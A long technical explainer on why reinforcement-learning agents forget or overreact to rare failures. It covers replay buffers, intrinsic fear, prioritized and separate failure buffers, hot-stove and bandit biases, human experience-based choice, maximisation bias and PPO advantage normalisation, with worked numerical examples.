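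Researchers call this effect interference, and they call the lasting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, reduce it in value-based agents by using activation functions with sparse gradients, so that training on one input leaves the outputs for most other inputs unchanged. This presumably also limits useful generalization, since the same overlap lets the network apply what it learned from one crash to similar states.

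### What a replay buffer holds

Replay counteracts interference by mixing old transitions into each training batch. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) lists protection against forgetting among the main functions of a buffer. How well this works for failures depends on their share of the stored data. If one stored transition in 100,000 is a failure and each batch holds 32 transitions, a failure appears in about one batch in 3,125.

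*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard replay setup for the deep Q-network (DQN). The buffer holds the latest million transitions, and the network trains on one batch of 32 for every four new transitions, so each transition is replayed eight times on average. At the failure rate above, the buffer holds ten failures. A new failure waits about 125,000 steps for its first replay, and about one in 3,000 leaves the buffer without being replayed. Schaul and colleagues noticed both the delays and the missed transitions in their own runs.

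The buffer discards its oldest contents first, so a million steps after the last failure, it holds no failures. Keeping every transition only slows the loss. If the agent failed ten times in its first million steps and never again, after 100 million steps a failure turns up once in 312,500 batches. In the Q-learning experiments of *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), very large buffers also brought back outdated transitions and slowed learning, and intermediate sizes worked best.

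In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One agent used soft actor–critic (SAC), which replays data from a buffer of the latest million transitions. The other used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates. PPO forgot the first task as soon as the second began. SAC retained it until about step 1.25 million, when data from the first task would still have made up a quarter of the buffer. When the tasks alternated at random, both agents did about as well on each as in separate training, so the networks had enough capacity for all four.

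Nolle and colleagues also tried to protect PPO without replay, using elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. By the end of the sequence, the success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without elastic weight consolidation and 76 points with its best settings. The forgotten parking manoeuvres made up a much larger part of the data than rare crashes do, but the mechanism of forgetting is the same.

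### From a safe policy back to failure

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) is the classic demonstration of networks forgetting failures. It describes a cycle. Training on the current data produces a safe policy, which then collects new data with almost no failures. Training on the new data produces a policy that fails again.

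They built a small task, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the cycle. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to the current position. The reward grows up to the right-hand edge, but if the player goes past the edge, they fall and the episode ends. A simple policy solves the task by moving right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above.

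A DQN with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly found a nearly optimal threshold. With further training, it alternated between that policy and one that always moved right. In every run, the rate of falls settled at a constant level that more training did not reduce. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the paper, attributes this to the shape of the reward. On the safe part of the hill, higher is always better, and a network that trains only on such data can easily extend the trend past the edge.

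The same thing happened on Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times and also settled at a constant failure rate, although a perfect policy never drops the pole. Some colleagues suspected that the cause was off-policy learning, in which the updates describe a different policy from the one that collects the data. Lipton et al. therefore repeated both tasks with expected Sarsa, whose target averages over the actions the current policy would take next, but it failed as well.

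That control makes off-policy learning an unlikely cause, but bootstrapping remains a possible one. Expected Sarsa still uses a neural network's estimates to compute its targets, which can become unstable for reasons unrelated to missing failures.

A large penalty does not break the cycle either. According to the later version, the Q-function stops discouraging a fatal path once the transitions that recorded it have left the buffer, however negative their rewards were.

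### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, keeps the memory of failures outside the Q-network. It assumes that the agent can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The algorithm then copies the last *k* states before the catastrophe, where *k* is the fear radius, into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer.

A second network, the fear model F, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of each of its training batches comes from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. Its output enters the Q-learning target as a penalty:

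r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

When the episode ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and grows gradually from zero early in training. In Adventure Seeker it reached 40, while the reward for a turn never exceeds 1. With λ at 40, a fear output of 0.1 gives a penalty of 4, which equals the most reward the agent can get from four turns at the top of the hill.

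Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep all of them, and F keeps training on them after the agent becomes safe. With a radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs.

Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter one, some agents ran for millions of steps with a few hundred failures, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, F rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when no action could save the pole and so a warning could not improve the policy. In the good runs, F often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which Lipton and colleagues think provided a more useful signal.

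On the Atari games Asteroids and Freeway, intrinsic fear clearly improved on the plain DQN. On Seaquest, in which a diver shoots fish and must surface for air, the agents with fear scored much higher but died about as often. They lost fewer lives early in training, but later accepted more deaths in exchange for more points. With λ at only 0.5, the extra points evidently outweighed the penalty.

### When the best policy goes near danger

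A penalty on danger states could make the agent too cautious. The first version of the paper proves that the penalty does not change the optimal policy, provided that this policy never enters a danger state and F is zero outside the danger states. Under these conditions, the penalty leaves the optimal policy's return unchanged and cannot raise the return of any other policy.

The assumption is strong, because Lipton and colleagues define a danger state by the length of the shortest path from it to a catastrophe, however unlikely that path is. On an ordinary two-lane road, a car is always a second or two from a head-on collision. In one of their examples, a robot barber earns more for a closer shave, and the catastrophe lies just past the best shave. In Adventure Seeker, the reward also leads the best policy to stay as close to the edge as the noise allows.

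The later version weakens the assumption. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then training with the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. At λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.05. At λ = 40, it reaches 1 when ε = 0.025 and becomes uninformative, because no policy can earn more than 1 per step.

A second theorem shows that the harm caused by errors in the fear model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N for N training samples. The proof measures those errors on the states that the final policy visits. But in the algorithm, the samples come from earlier policies and half of every batch consists of danger states, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

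Intrinsic fear also depends on there being recognisable danger states before the failure. Lipton and colleagues warn that the method might not work where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. On the fast route of the two-route example, nothing comes between the choice and the failure, so F would have no danger state to recognise.

### Replaying surprising transitions more often

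A simpler idea is to leave the critic as it is and replay failures more often. Schaul and colleagues choose transitions by the size of their TD error δ, on the reasoning that the network has most to learn where its prediction was worst. They draw transition *i* with probability

P(i) = pᵢᵃ ÷ Σ pₖᵃ

where the priority pᵢ is |δᵢ| plus a small constant, and the exponent *a* sets how strongly priorities count. In a second variant, pᵢ is 1 divided by the transition's rank in order of error. New transitions start at the highest priority, so that each enters a batch at least once.

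For the first variant, Schaul and colleagues chose *a* = 0.6. If a failure has an error of 20,010 and every other transition has an error of 5, each failure is drawn 4,002⁰·⁶ ≈ 145 times as often as an ordinary transition. If one transition in 100,000 is a failure, a failure appears about once in 22 batches, compared with once in 3,125 under uniform sampling. But the DQN agents in their experiments clipped errors to between −1 and 1, which would give the failure and the ordinary transitions equal priority.

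Oversampling alone would shift the learned values. The algorithm therefore multiplies each update by a weight proportional to 1/P(i), raised to a power that grows to 1 by the end of training. When the power reaches 1, the average update is the same as under uniform sampling, but each failure contributes many small steps instead of one very large one, which disrupts a neural network less.

On 49 Atari games, prioritised replay raised the median score of DQN from 48% to 106% of human level. In a small experiment closer to the problem of rare data, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images of five handwritten digits and tested on a balanced set. A network trained with prioritised sampling, without labels marking which digits were rare, performed nearly as well as one that gave the rare digits 100 times the weight. The data set stayed fixed during training, though, so the rare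 images could not disappear from it.

Prioritized replay has two weaknesses as a way to keep old failures. It doesn't change which transitions stay in the buffer, so failures still drop out after a million steps. It also updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. Once the critic has learned that a step off a cliff is fatal, the error for that transition is near zero, so its priority is low. If interference later raises the value estimate, the stored priority stays low, and the transition may leave the buffer before a replay corrects the estimate.

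Failures that happen by chance, by contrast, keep a high priority even when the network has nothing left to learn from them. At the correct value of −10.01 for the fast route, each stored failure still has a TD error of nearly −20,000. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the TD error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

### A separate buffer for failures

The direct way to keep failures is to store them separately and reserve part of every batch for them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), which concerns language models, gives the chance that a batch of *N* samples contains no old data as (1 − q)ᴺ, where *q* is the probability that each sample comes from the old data. This chance doesn't depend on the current policy. With q = 0.1 and N = 32, 3.4% of batches would contain no failure, compared with 99.97% in the ordinary buffer above.

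Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, apply this to a simulated four-legged robot. Their safety critic predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next *H* steps. It learns from recorded outcomes. A state is labelled "unsafe" if a fall followed within *H* steps, and the label counts for less the later the fall came. Safe and unsafe states go into separate buffers, and each batch is 20% safe states and 80% unsafe ones. Ju and colleagues separate them because a mixed buffer would fill with safe states as the policy improved, and the critic would forget earlier ways of falling.

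The system trains five critics independently and averages the most pessimistic 40% of their predictions. If the planned movement would reduce predicted safety too much, the system uses a formula to find the smallest correction that keeps the reduction acceptable. The policy trains with PPO and learns to choose movements that need fewer corrections.

In tests with random pushes, the critic gave much earlier warnings than SafeFall, a 2025 fall predictor for humanoid robots that Ju and colleagues retrained for comparison:

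| Test with pushes | Safety critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a fall, flat ground | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps |
| Warning before a fall, uneven ground | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |
| Unsafe episodes rated safe, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes rated safe, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |

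At 50 steps a second, 30 steps is 0.6 seconds. The critic missed fewer dangers than the other predictor but raised more false alarms. These error rates call for some caution, because Ju and colleagues also report an accuracy of only 62% for both predictors on flat ground. Error rates as low as the critic's would imply an accuracy of at least 84%, so the accuracy and the two error rates can't all follow the definitions given.

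The horizon *H* had much the same effect as the fear radius. With H = 1 the system reacted too late, and with H = 50 it often became too cautious. H = 25 worked best overall, though the paper's list of settings gives H = 5. Robots with the critic also withstood noise and pushes better than robots trained with PPO alone. But Ju and colleagues did not compare separate buffers with a single mixed one, so these results support the whole system but provide little evidence about the effect of separating the buffers.

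Lipton and colleagues had tried something similar. They trained a DQN with extra samples of its catastrophes and found that it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They report this in a sentence or two, without numbers, and in the later version of the paper they conclude that the danger zone seems to be necessary.

Several differences could explain why. Replaying a fatal transition lowers the value of the last action before the catastrophe. That information reaches earlier states, where the agent could still turn back, only through further updates on states that a safe policy may no longer visit. The fear model and the safety critic instead get a label for every state leading up to the failure. They are also separate networks with a single task, while a Q-network has to fit failures and ordinary rewards with the same parameters. Finally, Ju and colleagues push the robot and vary its physics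 throughout training, so new falls keep occurring. Neither paper reports an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

The negative result also weakens the original diagnosis. If the DQN kept failing only because its data no longer contained failures, putting them back should have helped. Forgetting probably contributed, but unstable bootstrapping may have too.

Labels from recorded outcomes can become outdated because they describe the policy that was acting at the time. A stumble that an early policy could not recover from stays in the unsafe buffer as a fall, even if the current policy would recover easily. Stored Q-learning transitions are less affected because the algorithm recomputes their targets from current estimates.

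Old failures can also mislead the actor. *FAR* (2026), a method for robots that retry after a failed attempt, keeps separate buffers for expert demonstrations, successes and failures. Its critic trains on all three, but the actor, which learns by imitating good actions, trains only on the demonstrations and successes.

### Learning a failure that comes late

The network must also learn from new failures, since the first example of a rare failure may arrive after millions of steps. By then the network may have plasticity loss, which *AltNet* (2025) defines as being harder to improve than a freshly initialised network. The precise cause of this loss is unknown.

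Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, identify one contributing factor, which is that new data have a smaller share of the gradient as training goes on. If the buffer keeps everything, the data from episode *k* make up 1/*k* of it when they are added, so a failure in episode 10,000 starts with a hundredth of the influence it would have had in episode 100. Wu and colleagues compensate by sampling recent transitions more often, with a weight that falls linearly with age to a fixed minimum. This improved learning on standard benchmarks, but with a single buffer it would also mean replaying old failures less often. Reserving a share of the samples for failures would prevent that.

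Another remedy is to reset the networks to random parameters at intervals and let them relearn from the buffer. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) reset SAC every 200,000 steps on three simulated walking and running tasks with added noise. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and overall the benefit grew with observation noise. In the hardest settings, diverging value estimates did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

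None of these tasks contained rare disasters, so the following account of failures is an inference. A reset erases everything the critic has learned about failures, and the critic can relearn only from what is still in the buffer. If the buffer is first-in-first-out and the policy has been safe for a long time, the buffer no longer contains any failures.

### What a balanced batch does to a probability

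Reserving half of each batch for failures inflates the critic's estimate of the probability of failure, because a classifier learns the proportions in its batches. Suppose failures make up 0.1% of the data and 50% of each batch. If the critic can't distinguish a state from the average one, it outputs 0.5, although the probability of failure there is 0.1%.

The correction is easiest in odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. In the data the odds are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, and in the batches they are 1. Balancing has therefore multiplied the odds by 999, and dividing by 999 undoes it:

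p ÷ (1 − p) = [output ÷ (1 − output)] ÷ 999

| Output of the classifier | Actual probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

For other proportions, the factor is the odds in the batches divided by the odds in the data. With 80% unsafe samples, as in Ju and colleagues' batches, and the same 0.1% in the data, the factor is 3,996, and an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.025%. They report no such correction. The formula assumes that sampling within each buffer is random and that the network fits its batches well. Alternatively, when half of each batch is failures, training can weight each failure by 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 and every other sample by 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998, so that the output needs no correction.

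The distortion preserves the order of the states, so a critic that only ranks dangers does not need the correction. But a penalty like λF cannot be read as an expected loss, because outputs of 0.5 and 0.99 produce penalties that differ by a factor of two, while the underlying probabilities differ by a factor of 90. The distortion may have helped in Cart-Pole. Danger states were a small fraction of the data, so a corrected F would have been close to zero at the mildly dangerous states whose outputs of 0.1 to 0.5 seemed useful.

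Q-values are more vulnerable because comparing them requires their magnitudes to be accurate. If half of the fast route's training samples were failures and nothing corrected for this, the critic would value the route at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20,000 = −9,995 instead of −10.01. It would still rank the two routes correctly, but with the same sampling it would also assign −9,995 to a fast route that fails once in a million trips and is worth 9.98.

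The correction depends on the failure rate of the current policy, which changes during training. If an improved policy lowers the rate from 1% to 0.01%, an output of 0.5 from a network trained on balanced batches corresponds to a failure probability of 0.01% instead of 1%. The agent would need about a million trips to measure the new rate with a relative error of 10%.

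## How avoiding a failed action freezes the estimate of its risk

In the calculations so far, agents usually kept taking the fast route whatever happened on it. A real agent gets data only on the actions it chooses. If a failure makes it give up an action, it gets no more data on that action, and its estimate of the risk stays where the failure left it.

### A good route abandoned

Change the two-route example so that a failure costs 2,000 instead of 20,000. The fast route is then worth

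0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 2,000 = 7.99

and is the better choice by 2.99 a trip. An agent with a step size of 0.01 has an estimate of +10 when the first failure comes. The update gives

10 + 0.01 × (−2,000 − 10) = −10.1

which is 18 points too low and well below the 5 of the safe route. A greedy agent, one that always takes the action with the highest estimate, now switches to the safe route and never returns. The safe route pays 5 each time, just as predicted, so nothing the agent meets afterwards hints at a mistake. After 3,000 trips, 95% of such agents have ended up on the worse route.

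Exploration lets the agent recover, but slowly. If it still takes the fast route on 5% of its trips, its estimate of that route's value after *m* uneventful fast trips is 10 − 20.1 × 0.99ᵐ, which passes 5 at the 139th. Reaching that point takes about 2,800 trips, of which about 2,640 are on the safe route. The agent gives up 2.99 points on each of these, or about 7,900 in total, which is nearly four times the loss from the failure. There is also a 13% chance that another failure interrupts the recovery.

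Overestimates, by contrast, correct themselves, because the agent takes the overrated action and collects data that lower the estimate. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called the bias that results from this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that jumps on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March argue that any process that repeats successful actions, whether in a person or an organisation, becomes biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even without a dislike of risk. The bias is weaker when learning is slow, imprecise or forgetful, but the learner then also stays longer with bad options. Denrell later extended the theory, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, to learners that choose a disliked option less often but don't drop it completely.

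### Too high for most learners, too low on average

Two papers prove general versions of this for plain averages. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, consider a learner that repeatedly picks one of several actions and averages the results of each. They need two conditions:

- If the learner would pick an action with a low average, it would also pick it with a higher average from the same number of samples, all else being equal.
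- When the learner doesn't pick an action, that action's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

Under these two conditions, the expected average of every action, at any time fixed in advance, is at most its true mean. They are equal only if the number of times the action is sampled doesn't depend on the results. Greedy and ε-greedy selection meet both conditions, and with only two actions the first condition is enough. In the smallest example, a learner tosses two coins once each, then tosses the one that looks better again. If both coins are fair, the expected average of each is 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

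Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias:

bias = −Cov(average, N) ÷ E[N]

Here N is the number of times the learner took the action. The formula requires only that the action has a finite mean and that the expected N is finite and above zero. If good results lead to more samples, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative.

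Most learners can underrate a rare danger, as found earlier, even when the average estimate across all learners overrates it. Suppose many greedy agents keep plain averages over 400 trips, with a failure giving a reward of −2,000. About 67% of them never have a failure and rate the fast route at +10, which is 2 points too high. The others abandon the route after their first failure, which freezes their estimate at a value that depends on when the failure happened. If it happened on the first trip, the estimate stays at −2,000. The mean over all agents is −2.5, which is 10.5 points too low. If all of them had driven the fast route 400 times regardless of failures, the mean would have been 7.99.

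A single learner is thus usually a little too bold before its first failure and often much too cautious after it.

Shin and colleagues also show that the rule for ending an experiment can bias an average upwards. In one of their examples, an experimenter samples until the first success and then reports the share of successes. The same formula gives the expected report of a tester who runs a system until its first failure and reports one failure in *n* trips. At a true failure rate of 0.001, the expected report is 0.0069, almost seven times the true rate.

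### What decides how long the caution lasts

Whether the caution is a mistake depends first on the failure rate and the loss. With a loss of 2,000, the fast route is the better choice as long as it fails less than once in 402 trips. With the original loss of 20,000, the first failure pushes the estimate to −190, a far larger error, but the agent is right to leave the route. In that case exploration is harmful because it eventually makes the bad route look attractive again. This takes 368 uneventful trips on the fast route, or about 7,400 trips in total for an agent that tries it 5% of the time.

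The step size α determines whether one failure is enough to make a greedy agent abandon the route. Each failure lowers an estimate of +10 by 2,010 times α, so below α = 0.0025 a single failure no longer pushes it under 5. A greedy agent with a constant step size will still leave eventually, when several failures happen close together. An agent that uses a plain average is less likely to leave, because each new trip changes the estimate less. About 40% of greedy agents that use plain averages ever abandon the route, most of them because the first failure came within the first 400 trips.

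The time to recover is inversely proportional to the rate of exploration. At 1% instead of 5%, the 139 trips take 13,900.

With a neural network, the agent can also come to avoid actions that never failed. If a second fast route looks similar enough that half of each change to the first route's estimate carries over to it, the first failure also lowers the second route's estimate by about 10 points, from +10 to just below zero, and the agent stops taking either route. Rich and Gureckis, in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe a related trap in people, who can develop a lasting bias because they attend to only some of an object's features. Because the network's parameters are shared, training on other states may also raise the estimate again and end the avoidance, as it does when networks forget failures, but this happens whether or not the action is safe.

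### Risk aversion that nobody programmed

Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that when two actions have the same mean reward and only one is risky, the probability that ε-greedy chooses the safe action approaches 1. A learner with no risk preference would eventually choose each action half the time.

The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's rewards when the safe action always gives a reward of 0. While the total is positive, the learner takes the risky action on nearly every trial, so the total soon crosses zero again. While it is negative, the learner takes the risky action only when it explores, so at ε = 0.1 the total changes about once in 20 trials. The total is therefore negative most of the time.

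The theorem assumes that:

- the learner keeps plain averages;
- ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that exploration never ends;
- the best action has a fixed payoff, and the rewards of all the others are spread symmetrically around their means.

In simulations, the learner was also risk-averse with some asymmetric rewards. When even the safest good action had random rewards, the learner still preferred it but sometimes chose others.

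Rare failures violate the assumption of symmetry. With a loss of 4,990 per failure, the fast and safe routes are both worth exactly 5. A greedy agent with a step size of 0.01 takes the fast route until its first failure, then always takes the safe one. For the first 692 trips, most such agents will look risk-seeking, and after that most will look risk-averse.

If the risky action is strictly better, ε-greedy eventually finds it, but Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, which used an exploration rate of 1/*t* on trial *t*, show that the bias can persist for a long time. Suppose an agent with this schedule has its first failure on trip 100, with a penalty of 2,000. It needs about 300 more fast trips to bring its average back above 5. The expected number of trips before exploration produces that many has more than 260 digits, so the guarantee of eventually finding the better action has no practical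 use here.

Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that action, so that results from rarely chosen actions count more. They prove that this removes the risk aversion for two actions with a mean of 0, one of them with a fixed reward, provided that exploration shrinks more slowly than 1/√*t*. In their simulations, it failed when they added a third action, and dividing by the full probability made the learner risk-seeking. The zero-mean requirement is also a serious limit, because the method would inflate the value of any rarely used route that usually gives a positive reward. A reward of 10 on a route chosen 5% of the time would count as about 45.

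The other correction adds a bonus to the estimate of each action, which is larger the less often the learner has tried it:

average + ρ√(ln t ÷ N)

With ρ large enough, this works for any number of actions with equal means. But the bonus has to match the spread of the rewards. On trip 3,000, with 100 trips on the fast route and ρ = 2, the bonus is 0.57, too small to offset an estimate of −10.1. Scaled up to a range of 2,010 points, it would exceed 1,100 and outweigh the difference between the routes for a very long time, so the agent would repeat the dangerous action many times to find out how dangerous it is.

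### People who learn from experience

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample outcomes from each for as long as they liked before making one choice for real money. Twenty-five students in each group answered each of the six problems.

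One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six.

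Much of this follows from how little the students sampled. The median was 15 draws per problem, or about seven per button, and 78% of the time the rare event came up less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all twelve students who saw the loss less often than expected gambled, compared with six of the other thirteen.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that small samples explain almost the whole effect. They reanalysed the original data using prospect theory, the standard account of how people treat described risks, according to which people give rare events too much weight. Most choices contradicted the theory's predictions from the true probabilities but matched its predictions from the frequencies each student had seen. Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked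 them to estimate the probabilities. These estimates were close to the observed frequencies. Prospect theory correctly predicted 40% of the choices from the true probabilities and 63% from the students' estimates.

This is good evidence that the students didn't misjudge what they had seen. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory, since guessing would match half of the choices. Hertwig and colleagues had also found a second possible cause: students seemed to give more weight to recent draws. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, compared with 59% for the first half. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) look for more causes besides sampling error.

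Free sampling largely removes the hot stove effect, because a bad draw doesn't reduce the student's payoff and the student can try the button again. The effect can be stronger when every press affects the payoff. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students in Kyoto choose 400 times between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4. They saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. Because the rare outcome is also the worst one here, small samples make the gamble look better, while the hot stove effect keeps people away from it. People chose the gamble 63% of the time in an earlier experiment of the same design by Barron and Erev, and 48% of the time in Kyoto.

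Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect is about as important as the reliance on small samples. But this conclusion compares two separate experiments, and other differences between the groups could explain the gap. The individual results are more suggestive. Three students pressed the better button exactly once in 400 trials, and two never pressed it. Fujikawa doesn't report whether the three students' single tries paid nothing.

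Other evidence goes against a strong hot stove effect. Biele, Erev and Ert's *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* reports two experiments in which the chances of a good outcome changed over time. The typical participant did not become risk-averse. Participants often repeated a risky choice even after a loss, which would have given them the data that a greedy learner misses.

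### The maximum pulls estimates upwards

Q-learning also has a bias in the opposite direction. Its target includes the highest estimate among the actions in the next state, and when the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is likely to have a positive error. Shin and colleagues give the basic case of ten actions that are all worth 0, each with an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5.

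Sutton and Barto call this maximisation bias and show it in a small task. From the start state, moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards vary widely around an average of −0.1. Moving left is therefore a mistake, but Q-learning at first strongly prefers it, because at least one of the many actions there usually has an estimated value above 0.

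Rare failures make the bias severe. Suppose a junction has ten roads, each as bad as the original fast route, with a true value of −10.01. After 500 trips on each, at least one road will almost certainly have no recorded failures. Q-learning then values the junction at +10 and passes that value back to every state that leads there.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates one of them at random after each step. When it updates Q₁, the target is

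r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

One table, Q₁, picks the action, and the other, Q₂, which has learned from different trips, supplies its value. An error that made the action look good in Q₁ is no more likely than usual to appear in Q₂. In Sutton and Barto's task, this practically eliminates the bias. In the standard deep Q-network, an older copy of the network both picks the action and supplies its value. In Double DQN, a later variant by Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, the current network picks the action and the older copy supplies the value. The two copies share much of their training, so their errors are not independent.

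Double Q-learning's estimate of the junction's value is correct on average but still wrong most of the time. Each table learns from about 250 trips on each road. The road that looks best in Q₁ had no failures in the trips Q₁ learned from, and there is a 78% chance that it had none in Q₂'s trips either. If so, the junction still gets a value of +10. Otherwise, its value is −70 or lower.

Some later algorithms go further and are deliberately pessimistic, using the lower of two estimates. At the junction, a failure in either record would then lower a road's value. But on the route where the penalty for a failure is only 2,000, one low estimate would also be enough to keep the agent away.

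## How a failure changes the policy, in control and in language models

A greedy agent stops choosing an action as soon as its estimated value falls below another action's. An actor–critic system adjusts its action probabilities after each batch of experience, and a failure affects its behavior only through this adjustment. The size of the adjustment depends on what the critic predicted and on normalization and clipping, two routine steps that can remove most of the difference between the effects of a disaster and a minor mistake.

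### One update after a failure

Suppose an actor takes the fast route half the time. Its policy has one parameter *z*, the logarithm of the odds π ÷ (1 − π), where π is the probability of the fast route. With a learning rate η, the simplest policy-gradient update after a trip with advantage A is

z ← z + ηA(1 − π) after a fast trip

z ← z − ηAπ after a safe trip

A correct critic values the starting point at (−10.01 + 5) ÷ 2, or about −2.5. Subtracting this from the return gives the advantage.

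| Trip | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, uneventful | 10 | +12.5 |
| Fast, with a failure | −20,000 | −19,997.5 |
| Safe | 5 | +7.5 |

With η = 0.001, one failure lowers *z* by 10, which reduces the probability of the fast route from 50% to 0.005%. The agent then collects almost no data on that route. An uneventful fast trip raises the probability by about 0.16 percentage points.

Fast trips without a failure have a larger advantage than safe trips, even though the critic's values are exact. The advantage averages −7.5 over all fast trips, so the policy moves in the right direction on average. But every balanced batch without a failure moves it towards the fast route, and a more accurate value for the starting point can't prevent this.

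The critic makes more difference when something gives warning of the failure. Suppose a self-driving truck rides its brakes down a long descent until they give out, and crashes 20 steps later. A critic that has learned what broken brakes lead to lowers its estimate by nearly 20,000 at the step where they give out. That step gets the strongly negative advantage, and the crash itself gets an advantage near zero because the estimate already accounted for it. If the critic has not learned this, the strongly negative advantage comes at the crash, and the one-step update penalises whatever the truck did last, which may have been a sensible attempt to steer clear.

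### When the mistake came long before the loss

Most implementations of PPO spread the surprise backwards with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the TD errors δ that follow an action:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

At λ = 0 only the next TD error counts. At λ = 1 the sum is the full return minus the critic's estimate.

In the earlier example, hidden damage causes a loss of 20,000 points 500 steps later. Without discounting, and with a critic that has not learned to recognise the damage, the only large TD error occurs at the loss. At λ = 0.99 the original mistake is penalised by only 131 points, as with a discount factor of 0.99, and at λ = 0.95 by less than a millionth of a point. At λ = 1 the mistake gets the full penalty, but so do the 499 or so harmless actions after it. Over many failures this misplaced blame would average out, because harmless actions occur just as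 often in good episodes, but one or two failures are too few for that.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, use a compromise from earlier work on language models that adapts λ to the length *L* of the episode:

λ = 1 − 1 ÷ (0.4L)

The final surprise then has a weight of about 8% at the first step, however long the episode is. In the example, the mistake would get a penalty of about 1,630.

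### How normalisation removes the size of a loss

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean from every advantage and divide by its standard deviation. This keeps updates at a similar scale across tasks, but it also discards the severity of a rare failure. Suppose *n* − 1 outcomes in a batch are equal and one is worse by a loss *L*. The mean falls by L/n, so the failure lies L(n − 1)/n below it, and the standard deviation is L√(n − 1)/n. Dividing one by the other cancels *L*:

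normalised advantage of the failure = −√(n − 1)

In a batch of 1,000, the failure gets −31.6 whether the loss was 20 points or 20 million, and each of the other 999 outcomes gets +0.03.

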